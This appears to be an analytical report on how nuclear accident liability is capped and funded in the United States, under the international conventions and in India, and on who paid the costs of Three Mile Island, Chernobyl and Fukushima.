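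Congress could cover the shortfall through general taxation, at a cost of a little over $600 per American household. It could instead charge the nuclear industry about $880 million per reactor, more than five times the maximum that owners now expect to pay. Paying that at $24.7 million a year would take another 35 years. Congress could also cover only some of the losses, or none. An international fund to which the United States belongs would add about $57 million, less than a tenth of 1% of the shortfall.

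The family cannot know which of these Congress would choose, and its prospects would depend on the state of the budget and on public sympathy for the victims. Supporters of the system can fairly say that Congress would be under great pressure to pay if tens of thousands of households were ruined. But this is a prediction about politics, and the family could not enforce it in court or borrow against it.

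The limit would rise if several reactors failed together. The Congressional Research Service calculates that it would be $47.8 billion for simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima in 2011. The calculation treats each reactor's release as a separate accident, so every owner would owe three sets of retrospective premiums, but the site's $500 million of insurance would pay only once. More than half of a $100 billion loss would still be above the cap.

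A homeowner can't insure the house against whatever the fund won't pay, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. If one of Fletcher's aeroplanes hit the house, an ordinary home insurance policy would normally pay, and the insurer could then pursue the plane's owner, but the policy pays nothing if fallout makes the house uninhabitable.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the exclusion exists because the Price-Anderson Act already covers these claims. That explains the exclusion for the first $16.3 billion, but not why people can't insure against losses above the cap, where the Act provides no money. One reason is probably that the pool that insures the reactors consists of ordinary property insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers). If they also covered the houses near a plant, they could have to pay twice for the same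 accident. Insurers also dislike risks that could cause severe losses for thousands of their customers on the same day.

The exclusion weakens a common defence of liability caps, that people who might be hurt can buy their own insurance. It applies to property and liability policies, so any health or life insurance the family has would still pay for an illness or a death. But the family can do little to protect itself against the loss of its house, which is probably most of what it owns, except live somewhere else.

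### Small reactors

The federal government no longer indemnifies large reactors for damage to the public, but it does indemnify small ones. The table shows the most each source would pay under current rules. It also includes the contractors that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy.

| Where the accident happens | Private insurance | Reactor owners' premiums | Federal government | Limit |
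|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor of 100 megawatts or more | $500 million | $15.8 billion | nothing | $16.3 billion |
| Reactor under 100 megawatts, with the most insurance the rules can require | $74 million | nothing | $486 million | $560 million |
| Energy Department site | none needed | nothing | $16.6 billion | $16.6 billion |

The owner of a reactor that generates less than 100 megawatts of electricity pays no retrospective premiums, and the premiums other owners pay do not cover an accident there. The owner buys between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the federal government indemnifies it for damage beyond that, up to a total of $560 million.

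For most of these reactors, the required insurance is $185 per kilowatt of heat, multiplied by a factor of between 1 and 2 depending on how many people live nearby. A reactor producing 200 megawatts of heat would therefore need $37 million of cover in the countryside and $74 million in a densely populated area. In the densely populated area, the government would bear up to $486 million, the same split between private and public money as for large reactors in 1966. The $560 million limit dates from 1957, and consumer prices have risen more than tenfold since.

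These rules mattered little while every commercial reactor was large, but many of the reactors companies now want to build are small. X-energy's design, planned for a site in Seadrift, Texas, produces 80 megawatts, and Oklo's produces 75. NuScale's design puts up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. The NRC approved it in 2025, although the first project that planned to use it had already been cancelled.

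NuScale's plant would generate up to 462 megawatts. If one reactor produced all of it, people nearby could claim on a $16.3 billion fund. Because six reactors would produce it, each under the 100-megawatt threshold, a single insurance policy of up to $74 million would cover the whole plant, and liability would be capped at $560 million. After a $1 billion accident, NuScale's neighbours would have to rely on Congress for $440 million that the larger fund would have covered.

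Supporters of small reactors might argue, perhaps correctly, that such an accident is much less likely because each unit contains less radioactive material and the newer designs have more passive safety features. But the threshold doesn't depend on a design's safety, so an old-fashioned 99-megawatt reactor would get the same treatment as an advanced one. The rule also applies to each reactor separately, even though the risk to neighbours depends on the damage a single event could do to the whole plant.

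Reactors of between 100 and 300 megawatts belong to the main scheme, but an owner may count several of them at one site as a single reactor if their combined output is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The owner of six 120-megawatt reactors would then owe up to $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, compared with $995.6 million if they counted separately. This makes some sense, since the owner of a single large reactor with the same output would also pay one premium.

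The cut-offs produce odd results, however. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, plans to build a GE Vernova Hitachi reactor that generates exactly 300 megawatts. Four of these on one site would generate 1,200 megawatts, and their owner would owe one premium. Holtec plans two 340-megawatt reactors in Michigan, each slightly too big to be grouped. Their owner would owe two premiums, though the pair would generate little more than half as much electricity.

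The NRC may reduce the requirements for the smallest reactors further. In early 2025 it was studying whether reactors under 100 megawatts should carry more cover. In May 2026 its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposed a faster licensing route for reactors of a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. Under the proposal, the NRC could require less insurance if it found, when reviewing an application, that the reactor posed less risk, and could charge a lower fee for the federal indemnity. An executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule.

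Requiring less insurance makes sense only if the worst plausible accident would do less damage. If accidents are rarer but just as damaging, victims need as much money as before, and insurers can reflect the lower risk by charging less for the same cover. The proposal partly ensures that the damage would be smaller, because a reactor would qualify only if it met limits on radiation dose and on the amount of nuclear material. But if the NRC underestimated the damage a reactor could do, the federal government would have to start paying indemnity sooner, and the owner might have paid a reduced fee for that indemnity.

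### Energy Department contractors

The government's largest direct commitment is to the companies and universities that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy. Since 1988, the department has had to indemnify its contractors in every contract that involves a risk of a nuclear accident. The limit for an accident in the United States has been $16.6 billion since 2023, and taxpayers would pay all of it. For certain accidents abroad, the limit is $500 million.

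Because the contractors would not pay the victims, the law uses penalties to make them careful. The department can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal charges for breaking the rules knowingly and wilfully. A nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its fees under the contract for the year of the violation. A university that caused billions of dollars of damage could therefore lose only that year's fees.

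The argument for public money is stronger here than for commercial reactors, because the government decides that the work should happen and hires someone to do it. When it pays the victims, it is paying for the risks of its own programme. This supports the indemnity but not the $16.6 billion limit. The Department of Energy wrote that the system assures injured people of "full and prompt compensation", but for damage above the limit they would depend on the same promise from Congress as the neighbours of a commercial plant.

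## How the international conventions limit liability

Fallout can cross a border within hours. A farmer whose land it contaminates then has to find out which country's courts will hear the claim, which country's law they will apply, and whether a foreign operator will have to obey the judgment. Since 1960, governments have agreed on several treaties that settle these questions in advance and let each country cap what its operators owe.

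According to its preamble, the Paris Convention of 1960 aims to give victims "adequate and equitable compensation" without hindering the development of nuclear energy. The current text is in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005).

### The shared rules

The main rules are much the same in every treaty. Even countries that have joined none of the treaties, such as China and South Korea, have similar rules in their own laws, according to WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a guide from an industry group for nuclear transport.

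Operators are strictly liable, so a victim must prove that the accident caused the damage but not that anyone was careless. The Paris Convention makes an exception for accidents that result directly from war or insurrection. Strict liability is the clearest gain for victims. In the United States, people hurt by a smaller release may still have to prove negligence.

The operator is also the only party liable. Victims know whom to sue, but they can't sue anyone else.

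Operators must carry insurance or other financial security. If that money falls short, the Paris Convention requires the state to supply the rest, up to at least €700 million. Victims will therefore be paid up to that amount even if the operator can't pay.

In exchange, victims usually have to accept a limit on total compensation. The treaties set only a minimum for this limit, and a country may choose a higher one or none.

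The conventions also limit how long victims have to claim. Under the current Paris Convention, they have 30 years from the accident to claim for death or injury and 10 years for anything else. The earlier version allowed 10 years for all claims, so a person whose cancer appeared 15 years after an accident could have been too late. This could still happen under the original Vienna Convention, a separate treaty of 1963.

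Claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, and the Paris Convention requires that country to choose a single court. That court can then share out a limited fund, as in America. It must treat foreign victims like local ones, and other member countries must enforce its judgments. But victims in other countries have to sue abroad, in a country whose government may own the plant or owe part of the compensation. The Paris Convention makes this easier by letting a government sue on behalf of any of its residents who agree.

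### Suing the supplier

Suppose again that a faulty valve causes a meltdown. Under the Paris Convention, victims can recover nothing from the valve's manufacturer, a rule lawyers call legal channelling. The operator can make the manufacturer reimburse it only if their contract says so. Under the American method, called economic channelling, a court may find the manufacturer liable, but the operator's insurance and the other reactor owners pay.

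Victims get the same money whether or not the manufacturer can be sued. The difference matters more to the manufacturer, which in the United States can still be sued and found at fault. Germany, Austria and Greece wanted to keep a similar option, so when they signed the Paris Convention, they reserved the right to leave other parties liable as long as the operator's insurance or state funds fully covered those parties' liability.

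Channelling liability to the operator is by itself compatible with Fletcher's theory, because it changes who pays without changing the victim's right to compensation. Victims are worse off only when the operator's money runs out and they can't claim from a richer supplier.

Channelling protects a supplier only where courts recognise it. If fallout reaches a country that has no liability treaty with the country where the accident happened, the ordinary rules for cross-border lawsuits decide which court hears the case, which law applies and who must pay. A court there might well allow a claim against the supplier. So suppliers and their lenders care a great deal about which countries have joined the conventions.

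### Paris and Brussels

The Paris Convention has 16 members. Thirteen of them also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963, which adds public money. They are Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Switzerland, Slovenia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Norway and Denmark. Greece, Portugal and Turkey have joined only the Paris Convention. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention review implementation and nuclear liability issues* (2026) counts 92 operating reactors in the Paris Convention countries, out of 415 worldwide.

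For decades, the Paris Convention set low limits on operators' liability. Before its latest revision, the minimum was about €6 million and the maximum about €19 million, at the 2021 exchange rates in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). Some countries' own laws already went well beyond these amounts.

In 2004 the members agreed to raise the minimum to €700 million and drop the maximum, but the change did not take effect until 1 January 2022. The European Union had told its member states to ratify together, and insurers hesitated to cover environmental restoration, preventive measures and injuries that appear decades later. They now cover the first two, but in most member countries operators need some other security for the late injuries. Insurers also needed more capacity. Britain's nuclear insurance pool could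 cover about €200 million in 2004 and €1.2 billion by 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* (2021).

In the Brussels countries, the operator's insurance now pays at least the first €700 million. The state where the reactor stands pays for damage above that, up to a total of €1.2 billion, and all the member states together pay the next €300 million. The table shows who would pay if the operator's limit were exactly €700 million.

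| Damage | Operator's insurance | State with the reactor | All members | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €500 million | €500 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| €1 billion | €700 million | €300 million | nothing | nothing |
| €1.4 billion | €700 million | €500 million | €200 million | nothing |
| €100 billion | €700 million | €500 million | €300 million | €98.5 billion |

In the largest accident, a family that lost a €400,000 house would receive about €6,000 if the court divided the money in proportion to losses. The family in the American example received about $65,000. The American fund is larger mainly because 95 reactors contribute to it. In Europe the other countries' taxpayers contribute instead, and much less. More than half of the €1.5 billion is public money, whereas the American fund for large reactors has none. A country can reduce the public share by raising its operators'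 limit, and the state's layer disappears if that limit reaches €1.2 billion.

The members divide their joint €300 million by a formula based 65% on the heat output of each country's reactors and 35% on its GDP. A country with half of the group's reactor output and a fifth of its GDP would pay 39.5%, or €118.5 million. A country with no reactors and 3% of the GDP would pay about €3 million.

The Paris rules protect the neighbours of small reactors better than the American rules do. A country may lower the operator's limit to €70 million for a low-risk installation, but it must still guarantee payment up to €700 million.

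### Vienna and the attempts to connect the treaties

The Vienna Convention is open to all countries and had 48 members in January 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Burkina Faso steps into nuclear era* (2026). The lowest liability cap it allows is $5 million, measured at the dollar's 1963 value in gold. Gold then cost $35 an ounce, so $5 million bought about 143,000 ounces, which would be worth about $570 million at $4,000 an ounce. How much a victim could collect therefore depends heavily on whether a country's law follows the gold clause or just the $5 million figure.

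A 1997 protocol replaced this with a minimum of 300 million special drawing rights (SDR), a unit whose value follows a basket of currencies. That was about €370 million in 2021. But the protocol binds only countries that join it separately, and just 15 had done so by 2021.

At first the Paris and Vienna conventions each protected only victims in their own member countries. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 showed how far contamination could travel, and two years later governments agreed a Joint Protocol to connect the two conventions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that if a reactor in a Paris country harms people in a Vienna country, those people can claim as though they lived in a Paris country, provided both countries have joined the protocol. The same applies in reverse. Not every country with reactors has joined. A treaty record from the International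 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2026) shows that the United Kingdom signed in 1988 but lists no ratification.

The most ambitious attempt at a single system is the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC), which governments adopted in 1997. A country can join if it belongs to the Paris or Vienna convention, or if its own law follows the shared rules. Each member must make at least 300 million SDR available for an accident at home, and if that is not enough, all members contribute to an international fund. About 90% of the contributions are based on each member's reactor capacity.

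The CSC took effect on 15 April 2015, three months after Japan joined. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) counts 12 members. They are Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and, since January 2026, the United Kingdom. Before the United Kingdom joined, the members had about 180 reactors, or 43% of those operating worldwide, according to the IAEA's *Fifth Meeting on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025).

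| Treaty | Minimum under national law | Added international money | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, as revised | €700 million | none | 16 |
| Brussels, as revised | €1.2 billion, including state money | €300 million | 13 |
| Vienna | $5 million at its 1963 gold value | none | 48 |
| Vienna, 1997 protocol | 300 million SDR | none | 15 in 2021 |
| CSC | 300 million SDR, which may include state money | depends on members' reactors | 12 |

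The CSC's fund would add only about $57 million after an American accident, so the convention appeals to exporting countries more because it channels liability to the plant operator. Poland wants to join, and one of the European Commission's reasons for allowing it is that an American consortium will build Poland's first nuclear plant. Membership would put both countries under the same liability rules. In return for this protection, US law charges American suppliers for the country's contributions to the fund. In early 2025 the Department of Energy was still working out how to divide the bill among them, and the Congressional Research Service reported that the industry was worried about the formula.

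### Countries without a cap

WNTI names Germany, Japan and Switzerland among the few countries where an operator's liability is unlimited. Their operators still carry limited insurance, because an insurer can't promise an unlimited sum. A pool of insurers can offer only as much as its members could lose without becoming insolvent. The Paris Convention therefore requires a country with unlimited liability to set a limit on the compulsory insurance, normally at €700 million or more.

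Where the law sets no cap, victims can claim against the operator's own assets as well as its insurance. If a company worth €10 billion carries €1 billion of insurance, they can collect up to €11 billion, compared with €1 billion if the law capped its liability at the insured amount. After a €100 billion accident, €89 billion would still be unpaid. The benefit would be much smaller if the company had put its reactor in a subsidiary with few other assets. Victims also still can't claim against the suppliers. Even in Japan, where liability is unlimited, the government had to provide money after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

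Companies in all three of these countries have run large reactors without a cap, which is some evidence against the claim that companies will run them only under one. It isn't evidence that the industry could do without any protection, because suppliers were still shielded and operators may have expected the state to help after a very large accident.

### India's two laws

Indian law used to expose nuclear suppliers to some liability. The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 capped an operator's liability at 15 billion rupees, about $170 million at recent exchange rates, but an operator that had paid could recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard service had caused the accident, even if their contract did not provide for this. World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* describes the rule as out of line with international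 practice and a barrier to private participation.

There was a good argument for giving plant operators in India a right to recover money from suppliers. Only state-owned companies could run nuclear plants there, so without this right the public would have paid for accidents that private suppliers caused. Suppliers are also usually best placed to prevent defects in what they make.

An operator could recover from a supplier only what the operator had paid, so a supplier could owe it at most about $170 million, which would be unlikely to ruin a large company. Suppliers may have worried more about another section of the Act, which preserved ordinary tort claims. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* describes these as claims against operators, but suppliers could not be sure that Indian courts wouldn't allow them against suppliers too.

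India's Parliament replaced the law in December 2025 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. The president assented on 20 December (Sharma, 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). The Act lets private companies run nuclear plants and removes the operator's automatic right to recover from suppliers. It also bars civil courts from hearing any matter that it assigns to the government or a claims commission, which The Wire interprets as ruling out tort claims. *Back in Play*, from the American think tank CSIS, concludes that US suppliers can now compete in India.

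The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) reported that the highest cap doubled to 30 billion rupees. But that cap applies only to reactors that produce more than 3,600 megawatts of heat. A reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity typically produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so its operator's cap is still 15 billion rupees. Smaller reactors now have lower caps than before. Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025* lists the lowest cap as 1 billion rupees, about $11 million, for reactors of up to 150 megawatts of heat.

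The government pays the difference between the operator's cap and 300 million SDR (roughly $400 million). After a bad accident at one of the smallest reactors, the operator would pay $11 million and taxpayers about $390 million. This split made little difference to taxpayers when the state owned every operator, but private companies can now own plants, and a lower cap is worth money to their shareholders.

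### Victims in countries that have not joined

Five members of the European Union (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta) belong to none of these treaties, but their residents still have some protection. Since 2022 the Paris Convention has covered damage in any country that has no nuclear installations. It also covers damage in non-member countries that have them, but only if their laws follow the same principles and offer "equivalent reciprocal benefits". In April 2026 the Paris members were still discussing how to apply that test.

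The extra money from the Brussels Convention is mostly for its own members. France's Cattenom power station is a few miles from Luxembourg, which has no nuclear installations. Suppose an accident there did €700 million of damage on each side of the border, and the operator's liability was limited to €700 million. If the court divided the operator's money equally, each side would receive €350 million. The French government would then owe the French victims the other €350 million under the Brussels Convention, but would owe the Luxembourg victims nothing. The French would recover all of their losses and the Luxembourgers only half, although the plant had put them in the same danger.

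The requirement of reciprocal benefits also differs from Fletcher's idea of reciprocity. It concerns the compensation that victims in one country would receive under the other's law, whereas Fletcher is concerned with the risks that two parties impose on each other. A farmer near the border poses no nuclear risk to anyone, whether or not there is a reactor elsewhere in the country.

The original Vienna Convention covers damage only in member countries and on the high seas. The 1997 protocol covers damage anywhere, but lets members exclude countries that have nuclear installations and don't offer reciprocal benefits. Under the CSC, coverage of non-members depends on the law of the country with the reactor and on any other treaties it has joined.

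People whom no treaty covers may also have an advantage, because no treaty obliges their own courts to apply the cap. Those courts might award full damages against the operator, or against a supplier with assets in the country. Such claims are far from certain to succeed, and a judgment may be worthless if the defendant's assets are all abroad. But they worry the industry enough that the British government cites fewer "unchanneled claims" as a reason to bring more countries into the CSC.

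In January 2026 the CSC's members agreed to stop asking countries without reactors to contribute to the fund. Among the current members, this would help only Benin and Montenegro, which together would otherwise owe about £4,000. All 12 members must ratify the change before it takes effect. If a country with no reactors joins, its residents get a claim on a limited fund after an accident in another member country, but they lose the chance to sue at home for the rest of their losses. Losing that chance was probably always a bigger drawback of joining than the contribution.

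## What nuclear accidents have cost and who paid

Three accidents at nuclear power stations show who has borne the losses. After Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid the plant's neighbours without using up the available cover. After Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet Union paid nobody abroad, so other governments compensated their own citizens. Fukushima in 2011 matters most for the debate about caps, because Japanese law did not cap the operator's liability and the operator still could not cover the losses.

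### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures, design problems and operators' mistakes caused part of a reactor's core to melt at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped, and Arceneaux and colleagues report no detectable effect on anyone's health. On 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children living within five miles to leave.

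Insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours of that advice. Their adjusters gave families money for food, lodging and transport and asked them to return whatever they did not spend. Families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and settled a class action by residents over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the total at about $71 million, including legal costs.

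That was about half of the $140 million of liability insurance then available. (Some accounts give $160 million, but insurers raised their limit to that only after the accident.) The Congressional Research Service (2018) repeats an older figure of $151 million for Three Mile Island from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, but this is probably the total for all American nuclear incidents up to about 2000. No American accident has used up the first layer of insurance, so reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium.

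The neighbours were paid quickly, but this was an easy test because their claims totalled $71 million, less than half of 1% of today's $16.3 billion limit. Cleaning up the plant cost far more, about $973 million over 12 years. That was the owner's own loss rather than third-party liability, so no cap applied. The owner could not afford it alone, so its insurers, its customers, other utilities and the state and federal governments contributed.

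Between 1957 and 2018, insurers handling American nuclear claims spent nearly two and a half times as much on legal and other expenses as they paid to claimants, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. Ten class actions cost about $291 million to handle. The insurers think almost all of those class actions had no legal basis, and that the courts did well to expose this. The insurers are not neutral, but the figures do support Holmes's complaint that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people.

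### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread contamination over much of Europe in April and May 1986. A sheep farmer in Wales or a reindeer herder in Sweden had clearly suffered a loss, and everyone knew which plant had caused it, but neither had a usable claim.

The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention, so no treaty gave foreign victims of Chernobyl a court to sue in, an operator liable without proof of fault, or a compensation fund. The Soviet state owned the plant, and courts in one country will not usually hear a claim for damages against another country's government. Victims could in theory have sued in Moscow, but they would very probably have lost. Governments could have claimed on their citizens' behalf under general international law, and some reserved the right to, but none did. It was unclear whether a state had to pay for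 such an accident without proof that it had broken an obligation, and governments with reactors of their own probably did not want to set a precedent.

Soviet membership of the Vienna Convention would have made little difference, because no country in Western Europe had joined and the convention allowed liability caps as low as about $50 million at 1986 gold prices.

The countries that received the fallout from Chernobyl paid for it. West Germany compensated its farmers under a national law that already covered accidents abroad. Sweden paid reindeer herders for meat too contaminated to sell. Britain restricted the movement and sale of sheep on nearly 10,000 farms and paid farmers £1.30 for each animal that inspectors checked. It did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

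In the Soviet Union, the state was both the operator and the only possible source of compensation. When the country broke up in 1991, the cost of resettlement, clean-up and benefits passed to Ukraine, Russia and Belarus. Belarus had no nuclear power station but received more of the fallout than any other republic, and in 1991 it spent about a fifth of its national budget on the consequences. Under Fletcher's theory, the Belarusians and the Welsh farmers had about as clear a right to compensation as anyone could have, but the amount they received depended on what their own governments could afford.

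### The rescue of TEPCO

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. A tsunami about 45 feet high then wrecked most of the plant's backup power, and three reactors overheated and melted.

Japanese law made the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), strictly liable without any cap, but required it to hold only ¥120 billion (a little over $1 billion) of insurance or other security for the plant. Private policies did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state had agreed to provide this money under an indemnity contract. TEPCO has received ¥188.9 billion in such indemnity payments, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). That is about 1.4% of what it now expects to owe.

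The law also excused an operator from liability if an exceptionally grave natural disaster caused the damage. The government held that this exception did not apply. If it had applied, TEPCO would have owed nothing, and victims would have depended entirely on whatever help the state chose to give.

TEPCO could not pay what it owed, but bankruptcy might have left the victims with very little, because TEPCO's bondholders had a legal right to collect first. A bankrupt company might also have struggled to supply Tokyo with electricity and keep the melted fuel cool. In May 2011 TEPCO accepted the government's terms for a rescue, agreeing to set no upper limit on compensation, cut costs as far as possible, and cooperate with an independent panel investigating its management.

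The government supports TEPCO through a state body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF). It gives the NDF special bonds that the NDF can exchange for cash. When TEPCO has claims to pay, it asks the NDF for money, and the NDF cashes some of the bonds and passes the money on as a grant. Because the money is a grant rather than a loan, TEPCO can pay trillions of yen in compensation without taking on debt that would make it insolvent.

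The bonds were worth ¥5 trillion at first, and the government has since raised the ceiling to ¥15.4 trillion, or about $103 billion at ¥150 to the dollar. By March 2026 TEPCO had received ¥11.5 trillion of this, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026), a news report on findings by Japan's Board of Audit. The government raises the cash through one-year bank loans, which the NDF repays from four sources.

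| Source of repayment | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| General contributions from all nuclear utilities | ¥194.6 billion a year, including ¥67.5 billion from TEPCO | utilities and their customers |
| Special contribution from TEPCO | between nothing and ¥230 billion a year since 2022; ¥40 billion for 2025 | TEPCO |
| Profit on selling the NDF's shares in TEPCO | target of ¥4 trillion; no sales so far | the state, as TEPCO's controlling shareholder |
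| State funds for storing contaminated soil | varies | taxpayers |

Japan's other utilities pay about ¥127 billion a year for an accident at a competitor's plant. American reactor owners would do the same through their retrospective premiums, but they agreed to this in advance and know the most they could owe. Japan imposed the contributions after the accident.

Electricity customers also pay part of the cost. According to TEPCO's later summary, the first rescue plan, in 2012, included ¥1 trillion of new capital from the state and an 8.46% rise in TEPCO's regulated rates. Utilities can recover their general contributions through their prices, but TEPCO cannot do this with its special contribution. Since 2020, some of the money has come from charges for using the transmission grid, so even households that buy power from companies with no reactors contribute.

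The state now holds more than half of the votes in TEPCO and sends its own officials to help run it. Under NDF and TEPCO's *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), the current business plan, TEPCO is supposed to provide about ¥500 billion a year, with ¥200 billion for compensation and ¥300 billion for dismantling the plant. From 2017 to 2024 it provided an average of ¥427 billion a year. NDF and TEPCO also concede in the plan that they see no path to the ¥4 trillion profit on the TEPCO shares. That would require NDF to sell them at an average of ¥1,500 each, and in the year to March 2026 they averaged ¥615.

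### Who will have paid by the end

The Board of Audit estimated that the government would recover the full ¥15.4 trillion in fiscal 2050 if TEPCO met its targets. TEPCO would by then have contributed about ¥5.1 trillion, or a third. If TEPCO's special contribution and share price did not change, the Board estimated that repayment would take until 2065.

If those targets were missed, the share sale would raise about ¥3 trillion less than planned. TEPCO would cover only ¥0.5 trillion of the shortfall by raising its own contributions, and other utilities, their customers and the state would have to provide the remaining ¥2.5 trillion.

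Neither date accounts for interest, which taxpayers pay. Interest totaled only ¥51 billion from 2011 to 2025, while Japanese rates were near zero. The Board of Audit estimates that at the average rate in March 2026, about 1.3%, it would be ¥102 billion a year, twice that total. TEPCO has the money interest-free for decades, a benefit that grows as rates rise.

TEPCO is now looking for outside investors. *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026) reported in December that they might receive a majority stake in its non-nuclear business. New capital could raise profits and the value of the NDF's shares. But TEPCO depends on that business to help pay for Fukushima, and outside owners will want a share of its earnings.

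### How much Fukushima cost

The latest official figures cover three kinds of cost, which news reports often combine.

| Cost | Current estimate | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to people and businesses | ¥8.5 trillion | ¥7.9 trillion |
| Decontamination and storage of contaminated soil | ¥5.3 trillion | ¥3.7 trillion |
| Decommissioning the plant | ¥8 trillion | about ¥2.1 trillion |

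TEPCO estimates the cost of compensation, decontamination and storage at ¥13.8 trillion, counting only what it can already calculate with some confidence. The government forecasts ¥15.4 trillion for the same items. Decommissioning brings the official total to about ¥23.4 trillion, or $156 billion at ¥150 to the dollar.

The ¥8 trillion estimate for decommissioning dates from 2016, and *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the final bill could be considerably higher. TEPCO had identified ¥5.4 trillion of costs by January 2026, and the Board of Audit has since put the figure at ¥5.8 trillion or more. Preparing to remove the melted fuel on a large scale will take another 12 to 15 years, and much of the cost of removing it is still unknown.

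Compensation has also grown. In February 2013, nearly two years after the accident, TEPCO expected to pay ¥3.2 trillion. Even without decontamination and storage, the estimate is now more than two and a half times that. Following court judgments, a government panel widened the guidelines on compensation for mental suffering in 2022, and TEPCO has since paid a further ¥348 billion to 1.37 million people, about ¥250,000 each. New losses arose after TEPCO began releasing treated water from the plant into the sea in 2023 and some countries restricted imports of Japanese seafood. The company has paid more than ¥90 billion for those losses.

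Those losses arose twelve years after the accident. The claims might have come too late under the Paris Convention, which sets a ten-year limit for losses other than death and injury. TEPCO says it will not reject claims solely because a time limit has passed.

The Congressional Research Service puts the Fukushima accident's damage to the public at more than $90 billion, a figure common in American discussions. It cites media reports that appear to date from 2021. By March 2022 TEPCO had paid about ¥10.4 trillion for compensation and decontamination, which is $95 billion at ¥110 to the dollar, a typical rate in 2021. The $90 billion is therefore probably the amount paid up to about that time. TEPCO has paid another ¥1.3 trillion since, but the yen has fallen, so the new total of ¥11.7 trillion is worth only $78 billion at ¥150 to the dollar.

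Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at over $200 billion, including support for evacuees, decontamination, replacement electricity for reactors that Japan shut down elsewhere, and damage to reputations. Much of this would never become a legal claim against TEPCO, so the $90 billion is closer to what a liability cap would govern, even though the accident cost the country something closer to $200 billion.

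### What the courts decided

Thousands of evacuees sued the government as well as TEPCO, arguing that regulators should have made the company prepare for a large tsunami. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable. It reasoned that defences built to experts' predictions would probably not have kept the water out, because the tsunami was much bigger than predicted.

Lower courts have followed that ruling, and evacuees have begun to drop their claims against the state. In August 2026, 176 people who had moved to Hokkaido did so as they settled with TEPCO, according to a Japan Times story reposted in nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). TEPCO apologised and paid an undisclosed sum, which the evacuees' lawyers called insufficient. The group's leader said they had accepted because they could not "endure any more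 exhaustion". Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported that a court had again ordered TEPCO to pay, and that more than 22,600 people were still living away from home in May 2026.

Shareholders separately sued TEPCO's former executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, nearly as much as TEPCO's total estimate for compensation and decontamination. No individual could pay more than a tiny fraction of that. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment, finding that the executives were not at fault because the warnings they had of such a tsunami were not reliable enough.

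On Fletcher's theory, that finding could excuse the executives without removing the victims' right to compensation. TEPCO is strictly liable, so it owes the money either way. The state has advanced nearly all of the compensation, although the Supreme Court found it not liable for the accident.

### Did it matter that Japan had no cap?

The absence of a cap probably helped the victims. They had a legal claim to everything they had lost, and the government designed its rescue around paying those claims. Under a cap of ¥120 billion, TEPCO could have stopped paying at that sum, and victims would have had to ask the government for the rest without a legal claim to it. Having no cap also cost TEPCO a great deal. Its contributions of ¥5.1 trillion, about $34 billion, would be more than double the entire American fund.

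But unlimited liability did not make TEPCO able to pay. Even if TEPCO meets every target, other utilities, customers and the state will pay two-thirds of the ¥15.4 trillion. When the damage is much greater than the company's wealth, insolvency shifts the loss to the public even where the law sets no cap.

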